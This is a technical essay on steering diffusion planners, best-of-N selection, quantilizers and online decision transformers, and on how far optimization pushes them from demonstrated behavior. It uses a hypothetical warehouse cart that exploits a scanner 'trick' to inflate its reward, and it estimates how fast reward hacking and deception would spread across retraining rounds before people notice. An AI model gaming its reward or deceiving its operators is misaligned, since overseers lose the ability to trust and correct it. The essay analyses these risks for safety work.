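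Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, analyzed what the weight w does. Their models generate single actions instead of whole plans, but the formula is the same:

P_steered(action) ∝ P_base(action) × P(success | action)^w

A weight w of 0 gives the base distribution, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. A weight above 1 counts the evidence of success more than once. If two actions are equally common and succeed 80% and 40% of the time, conditioning favors the better one by 2 to 1, and a weight of 3 favors it by 8 to 1. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average action in the same state. When the chance of success is proportional to the exponential of the advantage, the result is the tilted distribution with β = 1/w, so raising the weight is the same as weakening a KL penalty.

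A weight above 1 also raises the cap on density ratios. If a fraction q of base samples succeed, the cap is 1/q with ordinary conditioning and 1/q^w with a weight of w. Suppose nearly all of the cart's plans have a 10% chance of success, and one very rare plan is certain to succeed. Ordinary conditioning makes the rare plan about 10 times as likely as before, and a weight of 3 makes it about 1,000 times as likely.

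Frans and colleagues proved that, with exact advantages and exact sampling, every weight gives a policy at least as good as the base. They tested this on robots that must reach a given goal. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Task | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 4 | 30 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 42 | 53 |
| Moving one cube, using camera images | 13 | 37 |
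| Point in a maze with teleporters | 46 | 41 |
| Point in a large maze, with a second policy choosing subgoals | 75 | 57 |

Performance generally rose with the weight, but on some tasks it fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think the policy had probably moved too far from the data. The decline doesn't contradict their theorem, which compares each weight only with the base, not with other weights.

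One of their results doesn't fit the formula. In some experiments they counted an action as successful if its estimated advantage was at least zero, so its chance of success was either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the weight should not have mattered, yet changing it could still improve performance. This is probably because a half-denoised action may still turn out good or bad, so its chance of success lies between 0 and 1, and raising that chance to a different power gives a different value.

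Anyone who runs such a model can therefore change how hard it optimizes without retraining it. This makes it easier to find a good setting, but a model that behaved well in tests at a weight of 1 may behave differently at a weight of 3.

### What the critic learns and what exact guidance needs

Guidance with a critic has a similar gap between theory and practice. An unfinished plan could still become many different finished plans. To sample from the tilted distribution, here with β = 1, the program would need the gradient of

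ln(average of e^return)

where the average runs over those finished plans. Diffuser's critic learns by minimizing squared error, so even a perfect critic outputs the plain average return instead.

*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) argues that this mismatch pushes plans away from realistic behavior. The plain average is never higher than the exact quantity, so the critic underestimates that quantity. The paper also states that, for any return that isn't constant, the error in the gradient can be at least proportional to √d, where d is the number of values in the plan. This lower bound doubles when a plan has four times as many values.

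A low estimate does not always give a wrong gradient. A gradient measures slope, so an estimate that is too low by the same amount everywhere has exactly the right gradient. This happens when the return is a weighted sum of the values in the plan and the possible finished plans follow the distribution used in the proof, a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The exact quantity is then higher than the average by half the variance of the return, which is the same for every unfinished plan, so the gradient has no error, however long the plan is.

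The proof writes the error as the average of random noise multiplied by a weight that depends on the return. It relies on the weight's average being positive and the noise's length being about √d. But the noise averages zero in every direction, so the weight's average contributes nothing to the error, and the error's length can't exceed the weight's standard deviation, whatever d is.

The length of the error can still grow as √d for some returns, such as those that add up a separate curved reward for each value in the plan, because each reward can contribute its own error. The exact gradient then grows at the same rate, so the error stays the same share of the guidance. This argument therefore doesn't establish that long plans are harder to guide, though they may well be.

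The mismatch can also make a planner more conservative. In the warehouse cart example, suppose an unfinished plan will become either an ordinary trip with a return of 4 or the scanner trick with a return of 400, and the critic has learned the average return perfectly.

- If a small change raises the chance of the trick from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, the exact quantity rises by ln 2, or 0.69. The average return rises by 0.0000000004, so the critic gives almost no push toward the trick.
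- If a change raises the chance from 10% to 20%, the exact quantity again rises by 0.69, but the average return rises by 39.6.

The critic's guidance is weaker than exact guidance when the chance of the trick is below about one in 400, and stronger when the chance is higher. A planner that starts from ordinary trips may therefore never move toward the trick, even though almost every sample from the tilted distribution would use it. This protection is an unintended side effect of how the critic learns. It disappears if an unfinished plan comes close to the trick, and better guidance would remove it.

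### Plans that pass through walls

Diffusion planners sometimes produce plans that no agent can carry out, such as maze routes that go straight through walls. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) is mainly about such plans and presents an early method for detecting them without a map. The method adds heavy noise to a finished plan, has the diffusion model remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original. The average of this distance over several draws of noise is called the restoration gap. The model tends to restore a realistic plan to something close to the original, but it usually replaces a route through a wall with something else, because nothing in the training data resembles such a route. In a large maze, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps, and the plans with the largest gaps received the least reward.

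Lee and colleagues then trained a network to predict the gap and used it as a second guide, which pushed plans toward a smaller gap while the critic pushed them toward a higher return. In the large maze, the score rose from 123.5 to 135.4. But once the network's gradient steered the planner, the network was itself a proxy, with mistakes that the planner could exploit. As the planning budget increased, the planner began to produce adversarial plans, which had low predicted gaps but performed worse. The researchers reduced this problem by penalizing predictions that depended too heavily on a few moments in the plan, and the score reached 143.9.

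Lee and Choi's method, LoMAP, moves guided plans back toward the data without a second learned guide. After each guided step, it estimates what the finished plan would look like and finds the 5 to 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate. It adds the current amount of noise to those trajectories and finds the main directions in which they differ from one another. It then removes any part of the plan that lies outside those directions.

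They tested LoMAP on random pairs of start and goal positions in a large maze. A pair counted as a failure if even one of the plans drawn for it went through a wall:

| Plans drawn for each pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 38% |

Another method marked the walls with spheres and used a gradient to push plans out of them. It still failed on 61% of pairs with 30 plans, perhaps because gradients work poorly with the irregular shape of a maze.

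These planners received only a start and a goal, so the test does not show how many infeasible plans reward guidance causes. Diffuser drew routes through walls even without guidance toward a high return. The results for running robots are closer to the question, because planners for those tasks normally follow a critic's gradient. Lee and Choi compared each planned state with the state that the simulator produced from the same action. Projection lowered the squared error on all nine datasets, by 8% to 39%. They did not report the error without guidance, so their results do not show how much of the error guidance caused.

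Projection also raised the average score on those datasets from 77.5 to 82.8. In mazes with a four-legged robot, a planner that first chooses subgoals scored 86.7 with projection and 55.3 without it, partly because fewer subgoals lay beyond walls. Projecting back toward the data improved performance here, so designers have a reason to do it even if they don't care about safety. Lee and Choi acknowledge that projection may also prevent useful new behavior.

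### How strong the guidance should be

Lee and Choi chose the guidance scale separately for each task, from values between 0.0001 and 5, and did not report how it affected the number of infeasible plans. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Its method steers generated trajectories toward the actions a new policy would take, instead of toward reward. When the new policy was far from the recorded behavior, strong guidance produced trajectories whose states did not follow from their actions. Lowering the scale avoided this, as did reducing the guidance in the later rounds of denoising.

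Another approach restricts each step. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) uses the critic's gradient to choose a direction, but keeps each guided step close to the region that is likely under the unguided model. This prevents a steep gradient from moving the sample too far in a single step. It does not by itself limit how far the sample can move over many small steps in the same direction.

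No single guidance scale works for every task. In one set of maze experiments, the best scale changed with the position of an extra target, even though the maze and the model stayed the same. Targets farther from the usual route required larger adjustments to the balance between following the reward and staying realistic.

### Choosing the attitude to risk at run time

A critic that predicts only the average return doesn't capture how much outcomes vary. In *RS-Diffuser*, Gong (2026) trained a critic to predict the whole range of returns that might follow a plan. When the planner runs, the operator can choose which part of that range the gradient should raise, without retraining the planner or the critic. Raising the average of the worst 10% of outcomes favors cautious plans, and raising the average of the best 10% favors riskier ones.

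In the earlier choice between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten, a cautious planner that judges each option by its worst tenth of outcomes takes the 5, because the gamble pays 0 in those outcomes. A risk-seeking planner that judges by the best tenth gambles, because the gamble pays 10 there, and so repeats the mistake of conditioning on luck.

Gong tested several settings on a simulated running robot that sometimes received a large penalty for going too fast. These are the returns when the training data came from an expert:

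| What the guidance raises | Average of the worst 10% of episodes | Average of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | 826 | 1,361 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 793 | 1,409 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 742 | 1,463 |

The more cautious settings did better in bad episodes but worse on average. Each figure varied by more than 100 points between training runs, but the order was the same on all three datasets. On a separate task, where the direct route to a goal crossed a dangerous area, a four-legged robot spent 269 time steps in the area with RS-Diffuser and 1,902 with a diffusion policy that ignored risk.

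Gong defines both cautious and risk-seeking settings but reports results only for the cautious ones. The tables also include no version of RS-Diffuser that follows the plain average return, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over other methods comes from caution rather than the rest of its design.

Caution about returns is also different from caution about the reward. A cart that is cautious only about returns would have no reason to avoid the scanner trick, because the trick would earn about 400 every time and even its worst outcomes would look excellent.

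### When guided planners miss better plans

The best evidence that guidance leaves planners conservative comes from *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025), which describes this as a defect. The paper tested trained planners on new goals that required unfamiliar plans. In one task, an agent in a maze had to collect gold on its way to the exit. The gold lay off the shortest route, which the model had learned to prefer, and the planner received only a score based on the agent's distance from the gold. With ordinary guidance, the agent often kept to the usual route and missed the gold.

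In another task, a robot arm had to choose where to put four blocks. One location earned half credit and attracted the arm from a wide area, while another earned full credit but attracted it only from nearby. Planners with ordinary guidance often stacked all the blocks in the half-credit location.

The method that Jeon and colleagues propose searches more widely with the same trained model. It first draws a varied set of plans, using a force that pushes them apart. It then cuts each plan at a random point, adds some noise to the rest, and denoises it again with guidance toward the reward. Finally, it executes the plan with the highest score. They compared it with plain Diffuser and with the best of many guided plans:

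| Task | Diffuser | Best of many guided plans | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in a maze with a fixed exit | 6.8 | 21.1 | 43.7 |
| Gold in a maze with a random exit | 8.8 | 44.9 | 72.4 |
| Choosing where to put the blocks | 31.1 | 35.7 | 66.8 |
| Finding four goals in order of priority (goals found) | 1.5 | 61.3 | 66.1 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because Diffuser drew only one plan in at least the last two tasks. In the maze tasks, best of many used as many samples as the tree search's two stages combined. Even with many attempts, ordinary guidance missed most of the gold when the exit was fixed.

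Jeon and colleagues attribute the failures partly to a preference for familiar trajectories. Another, simpler cause on the block task is that the reward rises toward the worse location from most starting points, so any method that follows the gradient tends to end up there. Removing the force that spreads the plans apart lowered the score on that task only from 66.8 to 66.6. Most of the gain came from the second stage, which reworks existing plans.

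Their theory also covers an artificial reward with two peaks, where they argue that guidance starting from pure noise can settle on a peak outside the region the model learned. Plans there may be impossible to carry out. A planner can therefore miss good new plans on one task and choose plans outside the training data on another, depending on the shape of the reward and the strength of the guidance.

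These results are evidence that ordinary guidance is a weak optimizer. They are weaker evidence that the behavior model itself rules out unusual plans, because the tree search found much better plans with the same model. Like the better location for the blocks, the scanner trick has a high reward but is far from the usual plans. A cart with ordinary guidance would probably miss it, but if designers added a wider search to get better plans from the same model, they would also make the trick easier to find.

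## Evidence from planners that pick the best of many samples

The simplest way to steer a diffusion planner is to sample N unsteered plans and pick the one with the highest score. Researchers adopted this method, called selection, mainly because it performs well, but it is also the easiest to defend as safe.

### Why selection might be the cautious option

Picking the best of many samples can only return plans the behavior model produced without steering, whereas gradient guidance can push a plan outside what the model would ever produce. Choosing among 50 candidates makes no plan more than 50 times as likely as it was under the model, no matter how wrong the critic is.

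Scoring plans is also easier for the critic in selection than under guidance, which requires it to score half-denoised plans. The critic scores only finished plans in selection, and most of them resemble the recordings it was trained on.

The critic's errors still matter, because choosing the highest-scoring plan tends to favor those the critic overestimates most. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution. The winning plan's score is then too high by an average of 1.2 standard deviations with 5 candidates, 2.2 with 50, and 3.0 with 500. This overestimate alone does no harm, because the other candidates are no better.

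Picking the highest-scoring plan does harm when the critic's largest errors favor bad plans. A behavior model occasionally samples a route through a wall, and a critic that never saw such a route in training may score it highly because it is short. If the model samples one in every 500 plans on average, the chance of getting at least one is about 1% among 5 candidates, 10% among 50, and 63% among 500.

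### Selection compared with guidance

In their 2025 study, Lu and colleagues kept one planner fixed and changed only how they steered it. They tuned the guidance strength for each task, and for classifier-free guidance they also tuned the target return. These are the average D4RL scores, where selection chose among 50 plans:

| Task | Selection | Gradient guidance | Classifier-free guidance | No steering |
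|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a maze | 163.6 | 107.4 | 93.5 | 37.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 83.2 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 68.3 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 83.8 | 59.9 | 83.8 | 52.0 |

The comparison is slightly biased toward selection, because the researchers chose the planner's other settings for the version that used selection. One of these settings is the stride, the number of time steps between consecutive planned states. When each method uses its best stride, selection still scores higher in both kinds of maze, but classifier-free guidance scores higher in the kitchen, 88.6 to 83.8. On eight tasks with a robot hand, selection averaged 69.5, classifier-free guidance 67.7, gradient guidance 62.0, and no steering 60.9.

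Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the recordings contain plenty of near-optimal behavior, as in the maze data but not the kitchen data. That fits the method's main restriction, which is that selection can choose only from the plans the model samples. It therefore helps little when good plans are rare.

Ordinary candidates do not guarantee a good choice, though. When planned states were 5 time steps apart, choosing the plan the critic rated highest scored 29.6 in the four-legged robot's mazes, while a single plan drawn at random without steering scored 41.4. When the states were 25 steps apart, the critic helped a great deal, perhaps because plans that reach further ahead differ more clearly in how they end.

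Selection also explains only part of the planner's main results. The planner averaged 83.2 in the four-legged robot's mazes, where the published score for the original Diffuser was 13.3. But it reached 68.3 without any steering, so most of the improvement came from other changes. It uses a transformer, plans only widely spaced states, and leaves the actions to a separate network. In the kitchen tasks, replacing the transformer with the older type of network cut the score from 83.8 to 24.6.

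### How much of the competence comes from the critic

Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *RAPiD*, checked whether the benefit comes from drawing many candidates or from ranking them. Their system is a planner for self-driving cars, but they also tested the method on the four-legged robot. They compared a single sample, a random one of 32 samples, and the critic's choice among 32. The scores are the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

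| Maze and recordings | Critic's choice of 32 | Random one of 32 | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "diverse" | 81.9 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Medium, "play" | 73.4 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Large, "play" | 57.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Large, "diverse" | 48.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Nearly all the competence came from the critic. At every time step, the agent chose from a set of sampled single actions rather than whole plans. Each choice could make an action at most 32 times likelier. The success rate in the last row could rise by more than that, a factor of about 38, because the limit applies to each choice and not to a whole run.

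This counts somewhat against the idea that selecting among samples keeps an agent close to its demonstrators. The behavior model limited the robot's candidate actions, but the critic determined where the robot went. The same planner would presumably have taken the robot to the wrong destination if the critic had scored that destination highly.

The result does not hold for every planner. In another team's tests of whole plans, a single plan sampled without steering scored 63.6 on the maze where Reddy and colleagues' single sample scored 7.8. In their own driving tests, a single plan scored 79.20, a plan picked at random from 32 scored 79.15, and the critic's pick scored 82.13. The driving model was already competent, so using the critic raised the score by much less.

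### Drawing more candidates

Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the planner from the 2025 study and varied the number of candidates:

| Task | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots | 60.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Ball in a maze | 39.7 | 125.4 | 141.9 | 158.5 | 164.2 |
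| Four-legged robot in a maze | 71.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 52.9 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

Five candidates gave more than two-thirds of the largest gain on every kind of task. Designers who stopped there would also ensure that no plan was more than 5 times as likely in a single choice as under the behavior model. Increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 500 raises that limit tenfold, and it lowered the average score on two of the four kinds of task.

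Scores on individual mazes changed more than the averages. On one medium maze, the four-legged robot's score fell from 86.4 with 5 candidates to 62.2 with 500, below the 66.6 it got from a single draw. On a maze of the same size with different recordings, 500 candidates gave the best score, 84.6. The best number of candidates therefore depends on the data and the critic as well as the task.

Ki and colleagues attribute the harm to off-distribution plans with inflated scores. Their pictures of a large ball maze show the planner choosing such plans when it picks from 500 or 5,000 candidates. Yet the agent's average score in that maze was no lower with 500 candidates than with 50. The agent samples new plans at every step and carries out only the start of the one it chooses, so it can probably recover from some bad choices.

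Another objection to picking the best of many samples is that it may miss valuable plans that the model rarely draws. This is an advantage for anyone who wants the agent to stay conservative.

Prior Guidance, the alternative Ki and colleagues propose, draws only one plan. It uses a version of the diffusion model in which each starting noise leads to one plan. A second network learns which starting noise leads to high-scoring plans, with a penalty for moving away from the usual noise distribution. If the match between noises and plans is one-to-one, the divergence between the learned and usual noise distributions equals the divergence between the plan distributions they produce. Designers can then calculate the divergence between plan distributions, which they normally can't do for a diffusion model. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that the match is only approximate when denoising takes a limited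 number of steps.

Prior Guidance scored higher than its paper's own version of best-of-many selection, by 81.3 to 74.8 in the kitchen tasks and 83.4 to 79.9 in the four-legged robot's mazes. But the original planner had scored 83.8 and 83.2 on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether Prior Guidance improves performance or mainly saves computing time.

Prior Guidance also lacks the cap on density ratios that best of N has. It penalizes KL(base ‖ steered), the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty, which in general does almost nothing to limit rare disasters. A planner that chose a disastrous plan 10% of the time and otherwise copied the base would have a divergence of only about 0.1 nats, however rare the disaster was originally. Prior Guidance can't make that exact change, because its noise has to follow a bell curve in each dimension. Best of N rules out such a change for any sufficiently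 rare plan, whatever the shape of the noise.

### High scores for plans the agent cannot carry out

In 2026 work on action gating, another team, also cited as Lu and colleagues, gave a planner 500 candidate routes in a ball maze. Ordinary selection sometimes chose routes that went through walls or left the maze.

Their filter, SAGE, checks the first ten steps of each candidate against a network's predictions of where the actions would lead. It discards the 20% of candidates with the largest disagreement and picks from the rest by

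critic's score − 0.1 × disagreement

To test the measure, the researchers took recorded trajectories and shuffled the actions within a short stretch. Each action was still realistic but no longer fitted the states around it. When they compared a shuffled step with an untouched one, the shuffled step had the larger disagreement 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. With simpler dynamics models, the figure was about 88%.

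The filter raised the kitchen score from 81.8 to 85.6 and the score in the four-legged robot's mazes from 81.6 to 84.5. The gain in the ball mazes was too small to be statistically reliable. These results suggest that impossible first steps caused only some of the remaining failures, or that the filter missed many such steps. Discarding too many candidates removed good plans, and weighting the disagreement too heavily favored plans that were easy to predict over plans that earned a high return.

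The filter only chooses among the same N draws, so density ratios still cannot exceed N. Designers can add any number of such checks without weakening this guarantee.

### When better candidates lead to a worse choice

Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, found a case in simulated driving where a better set of plans did not lead to better behavior. They copied the simulator's state, ran every candidate plan from that state for eight seconds, and scored the results. The selector had not been trained on those scores, so the researchers could compare its choice with the plan that scored best.

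They first improved the plan generator and left the selector unchanged. The average score of the best available plan rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the average score of the chosen plan fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The drop was small, but it appeared in all five training runs. The average gap between the best available plan and the chosen one grew from 0.51 to 1.72 points.

This selector learned from imitation rather than reward, so the result does not directly measure errors in a reward critic. A reward critic could fail in the same way if a new generator produced plans that the critic ranks inaccurately.

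Pei and colleagues then kept their full generator fixed and changed the selector. The imitation selector picked the best plan 56.4% of the time, a handwritten rule 68.9%, and their own trained selector 86.6%. The average shortfall fell from 2.50 points to 0.62. A planner with a weak selector therefore optimizes less strongly than one would expect from its number of candidates, and improving the selector may make its behavior more extreme even if N stays the same.

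### From the plan to the action

Planners that generate only states need another network, called an inverse dynamics model, to find an action that leads to the next planned state. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, point out that this step has a preference of its own:

P(action | state, planned next state) ∝ P(planned next state | state, action) × P_data(action | state)

The first factor favors actions that are likely to reach the planned state, and the second favors actions that were common in the recordings. When several actions would work, the agent therefore favors the ones its demonstrators took most often.

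For example, suppose the warehouse cart's plan puts it one meter ahead, and gentle and hard acceleration are equally likely to get it there. If the recorded carts accelerated gently nine times out of ten, the cart will do so 90% of the time, even if the critic scores hard acceleration higher. This adds a second source of conservatism after the choice of plan.

An and Zhou treat it as a weakness. They replace the second factor with a policy trained to favor high-value actions, while keeping the factor that makes the action fit the plan. If that policy accelerated hard 60% of the time in this situation, the cart would too, making hard acceleration six times as likely without changing the plan. The increase would therefore not count toward a limit on how far selection shifts the plans. Designers have a reason to use this method, because it raised the planner's average return on running robots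 and in both kinds of maze.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

D4RL uses the simulator's reward as the true utility, so a falling score at large N is evidence of critic errors or infeasible plans, but not of a badly chosen reward. The maze tasks also give a planner little to exploit, since the agent earns reward by being at the goal.

The driving work by Reddy and colleagues comes closer to separating a proxy from the true score. They trained the critic on a modified reward that raised the weight on comfort from 2 to 5, cut the weight on progress from 5 to 2, and added a term for distance from the car ahead. The benchmark's own weights did not change. In one set of tests with reactive traffic, their planner avoided collisions slightly more often than the diffusion planner it was based on but made less progress, and it scored 82.13 on the benchmark, compared with 82.80 for the diffusion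 planner.

Choosing among 32 plans by the modified reward raised both progress and the benchmark score compared with a single plan from the same model, so selection did not cause that loss. The benefit leveled off beyond 32 candidates. But the modified reward and the benchmark's reward both describe good driving and differ mainly in emphasis, so a planner that exploits one has little room to do badly on the other.

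Deliberately faulty rewards are a harder test. The synthetic best-of-N simulations and Carey's tests of quantilizers both used such rewards, but neither involved a diffusion planner. To test one directly, researchers could train the critic on a reward with a known loophole, include a few recordings in which the loophole is exploited by accident, and measure true utility as N rises. Varying how often this happens in the recordings would show whether the planner exploits the loophole about as often as the limit on density ratios allows.

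Average scores would be a poor way to detect the rarest failures. The 2025 study and SAGE used 500 test runs per task. A disaster that happens in one run out of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 runs, and one such failure in a maze would lower the success rate by 0.2 percentage points.

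## How small departures add up over steps and retraining

The limits on density ratios (N for best of N and 1/q for a quantilizer) apply only to a single draw. An agent that chooses again at every step makes many draws, and so does a model that learns from its own behavior and then chooses again.

### Choosing one step at a time

Suppose the warehouse cart chooses 20 times between waiting beside the scanner and moving on, and waiting always earns a slightly higher proxy reward. If the recorded carts waited half the time at each choice, they would wait all 20 times in about one trip in a million (2^20 is 1,048,576).

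A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that chooses among whole trips can at most double the chance of this one, to about two in a million. If it instead picks from the top half of actions at each step, it waits every time, because waiting fills the top half. No single action has become more than twice as likely, but the whole trip has become a million times likelier. Over T steps, the limit is

density ratio of the whole trajectory ≤ (1/q)^T

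The KL divergence grows more slowly because it adds up over steps instead of multiplying. Here it reaches 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, compared with at most 0.69 nats for one choice among whole trips. To keep the limit for the whole trip at 2, the stepwise quantilizer could discard only the worst 3.4% of actions at each step.

The simplest remedy is to treat a multi-step task as one choice among complete policies, as Carey did. His quantilizers imitated the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward over the whole episode. This keeps the limit at 1/q but leaves few demonstrations to imitate. He had 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1% would be about four games.

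Taylor also considered agents that make a series of choices, assuming that the choices are independent and that their hidden harms add up. If each choice at most doubles its expected harm, the total expected harm also at most doubles, however many choices there are. Compounding is therefore a problem mainly for harms that require a particular combination of actions, like the 20 waits.

Her approach extends to agents whose actions affect what happens next. The designers assume that any hidden cost belongs to particular states and adds up over time. The agent then maximizes

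average reward − η × (largest density ratio of any state)

Here the density ratio is the share of time the agent spends in a state divided by the share the demonstrators spent there, and η is the designers' assumed upper limit on the demonstrators' average hidden cost. This guarantees a minimum average true utility, and a computer can find the best policy efficiently if the environment is small and fully known.

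This guarantee depends on what the designers include in a state. Suppose a state records only the cart's position, and the recorded carts spent 5% of their time at the desk. A cart that never leaves the desk has a ratio of only 20. If the state also records how often the cart has scanned its current parcel, the scanner trick passes through states that no recorded cart reached, so its ratio is infinite and the agent will never use it.

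### What replanning does to the limit

Most of the planners in the earlier experiments sample a plan, carry out its first one or few actions, and sample again. Whether the departures compound depends on whether each new sample continues the original request or makes a new request.

A decision transformer conditions on the same total reward throughout a trajectory, because the program subtracts each reward received from the target. If the network has learned the recorded distribution exactly, samples its actions, and acts in a world without randomness, choosing actions one at a time gives every trajectory the same probability as sampling the whole trajectory at once under that condition. The limit therefore stays at 1/q for any number of steps. Exponential weighting can also be applied step by step without compounding, but the program has to estimate the average of exp(total reward) after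 each possible action, which probably requires a separate reward model.

Best of N repeats its selection each time it makes a new plan. Suppose the cart draws ten plans, each with 20 independent and equally likely choices between waiting and moving on, and picks the plan with the most waits. If it carries out the whole plan, the chance of 20 waits is about one in 100,000. If it carries out only the first action and then draws ten new 20-step plans, it waits with a probability of 67% at each step, and the chance of 20 waits is about one in 3,000. That is about 350 times the probability without selection, which is far above the limit of 10 times for one round of selection but far below the theoretical limit of 10^20 times for 20 rounds.

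A KL penalty can reset in the same way. *Generative Actor Critic* (Qin, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that chooses a compressed description of a whole trajectory and can revise it during the episode. Each revision maximizes the expected return minus the divergence from what the behavior model would do given everything that has happened so far. If earlier choices have already led the agent somewhere unusual, the penalty measures only further divergence from that point. The agents in the silent-teacher experiment also needed little of their budget once silence had become the expected continuation, but a single budget covered the whole episode. When the penalty resets at every revision, there is no such limit on the total divergence.

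Designers could have the agent carry out each plan in full, as Janner and colleagues did in mazes, but it then couldn't correct the model's mistakes along the way. They could also keep a running total of the divergence since the start of the episode and stop steering when it reaches a limit. After that, the agent would still replan, but by drawing ordinary plans from the behavior model.

### A model that learns from its own behavior

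Retraining on the agent's own behavior changes the base distribution itself. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, developed the best-known version. For the running robots, it works like this:

1. They train a decision transformer on recordings and fill a buffer with the 1,000 recordings that have the highest returns.
2. They ask for twice an expert's return, and the agent acts for one episode, sampling its actions so that it tries some new things.
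3. The program replaces the requested return with the return the agent actually earned, so the network learns what its actions really led to.
4. The new episode enters the buffer and the oldest one leaves.
5. The program updates the network 300 times on the buffer and goes back to step 2.

During 200,000 steps of practice, the average score on eight running-robot datasets rose from 69.4 to 75.6. Most of the gain came from one Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 67.0 to 97.5, and three of the eight scores hardly changed. In a simple maze, a four-legged robot's score rose from 53.1 to 88.5.

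The training also requires a minimum amount of randomness in the agent's actions, averaged over stretches of 20 steps. This helps the agent explore, but by design the model gives some probability to actions the demonstrators would not have taken.

Practice also changed how the agent responded to its target return. Before practice, a Hopper agent's return rose with the target over a wide range. Afterward, all but very low targets produced about the same return, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. This weakens one of the simplest precautions, setting an ordinary target, because the model may no longer be able to behave ordinarily.

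The method still relies heavily on its initial recordings. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) tested it without any recordings on a set of simple control tasks. It did worse than basic one-step methods, and its performance dropped quickly when tasks lasted 100 steps instead of 20. Researchers are still extending the method, for example to agents that sometimes miss observations (*OnDeFog*, 2026).

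### How fast a new behavior spreads

Marks called the general approach *online generative modeling*. He hoped it would let agents surpass their demonstrators while keeping much of the safety of imitation, because new behavior would spread slowly. If an agent deceives its operators once and earns a high reward, deception is still rare in the data, so the retrained model should rarely produce it. People could give the first attempts negative feedback before deception became common in the data.

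He also worried that if nobody intervened for enough rounds, the agent might treat breaking vases, deception and reward hacking as both normal and highly rewarded.

We can estimate how much time people would have under repeated filtering. Suppose that in each round the designers keep the top tenth of the model's plans and retrain the model on those alone. The scanner trick always ranks in the top tenth, so each round makes it ten times likelier. If its probability starts at one in a million, it reaches one in ten after five rounds, and after a sixth the model produces nothing else.

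That calculation assumes that the model keeps producing the trick at exactly the expected rate. If each round consists of 1,000 plans, the first round has only a 0.1% chance of including the trick, and retraining on plans without it may make it rarer still. But if the trick does appear once, it spreads quickly:

| Round after discovery | Uses of the trick among 1,000 plans | Share of the 100 plans kept |
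|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1% |
| Second | About 10 | About 10% |
| Third | About 100 | About 100% |

A person who read 50 random plans per round would have a 5% chance of seeing the trick in the first round, about 40% in the second, and over 99% in the third. Someone who always read the highest-scoring plan would see it immediately. Marks's hope is therefore reasonable for harms that people can recognize, provided they look at the right plans and can stop the next round. It is less convincing for deception, which might look like good work to the person checking.

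### Keeping some of the original data

As a safeguard, Marks suggested drawing a fixed share of each round's training data, such as 50%, from the original human recordings. If the other half comes from the top tenth of the model's plans, the trick becomes about five times as likely each round, instead of ten times. After five rounds, it makes up 0.35% of the model's plans, compared with 10% without the safeguard.

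The trick keeps spreading, though, and by the ninth round half of the plans use it. An agent that acts on the top tenth of plans would then use the trick every time, even though half of its training data still comes from people who never would.

The growth stops only if the human share exceeds 1 − q, which is 90% when the designers keep the top tenth. At 95%, the trick's probability levels off at about 1.9 times its original value, and an agent acting on the top tenth uses the trick at most 19 times as often as the original model would have. The same arithmetic applies to every new plan, including improvements the designers want, so a human share large enough to guarantee safety also removes most of the benefit of repeated retraining, unless people review the new plans and let the good ones spread.

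The online decision transformer has no such safeguard. Its buffer drops the oldest trajectories first, so after 1,000 episodes nothing from the original data remains. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) also describes the offline data as gradually being replaced by the agent's own. The main results come from early in this process, since 200,000 steps replace only 200 trajectories if every episode runs its full 1,000 steps.

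On Hopper, Zheng and colleagues tested the percentile targets that Marks preferred, updating them as the data changed. These targets did worse than a fixed target of twice an expert's return. Higher percentiles also did better than lower ones, so designers who care only about scores would choose the less cautious settings.

Qin and colleagues built a planner that, during practice, targets returns slightly higher than those in its data and then learns from the trajectories it collects. They report that it gained more from practice than leading alternatives did. The small increases keep each round's change modest, but they do not limit the total change over many rounds, because the targets rise along with the data.

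### Robots that improve over rounds

The most practical recent example comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, which they had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then improved it in rounds:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. An expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
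2. A second network learns to predict how much longer the task will take. From its predictions, the program estimates each action's advantage over the usual action.
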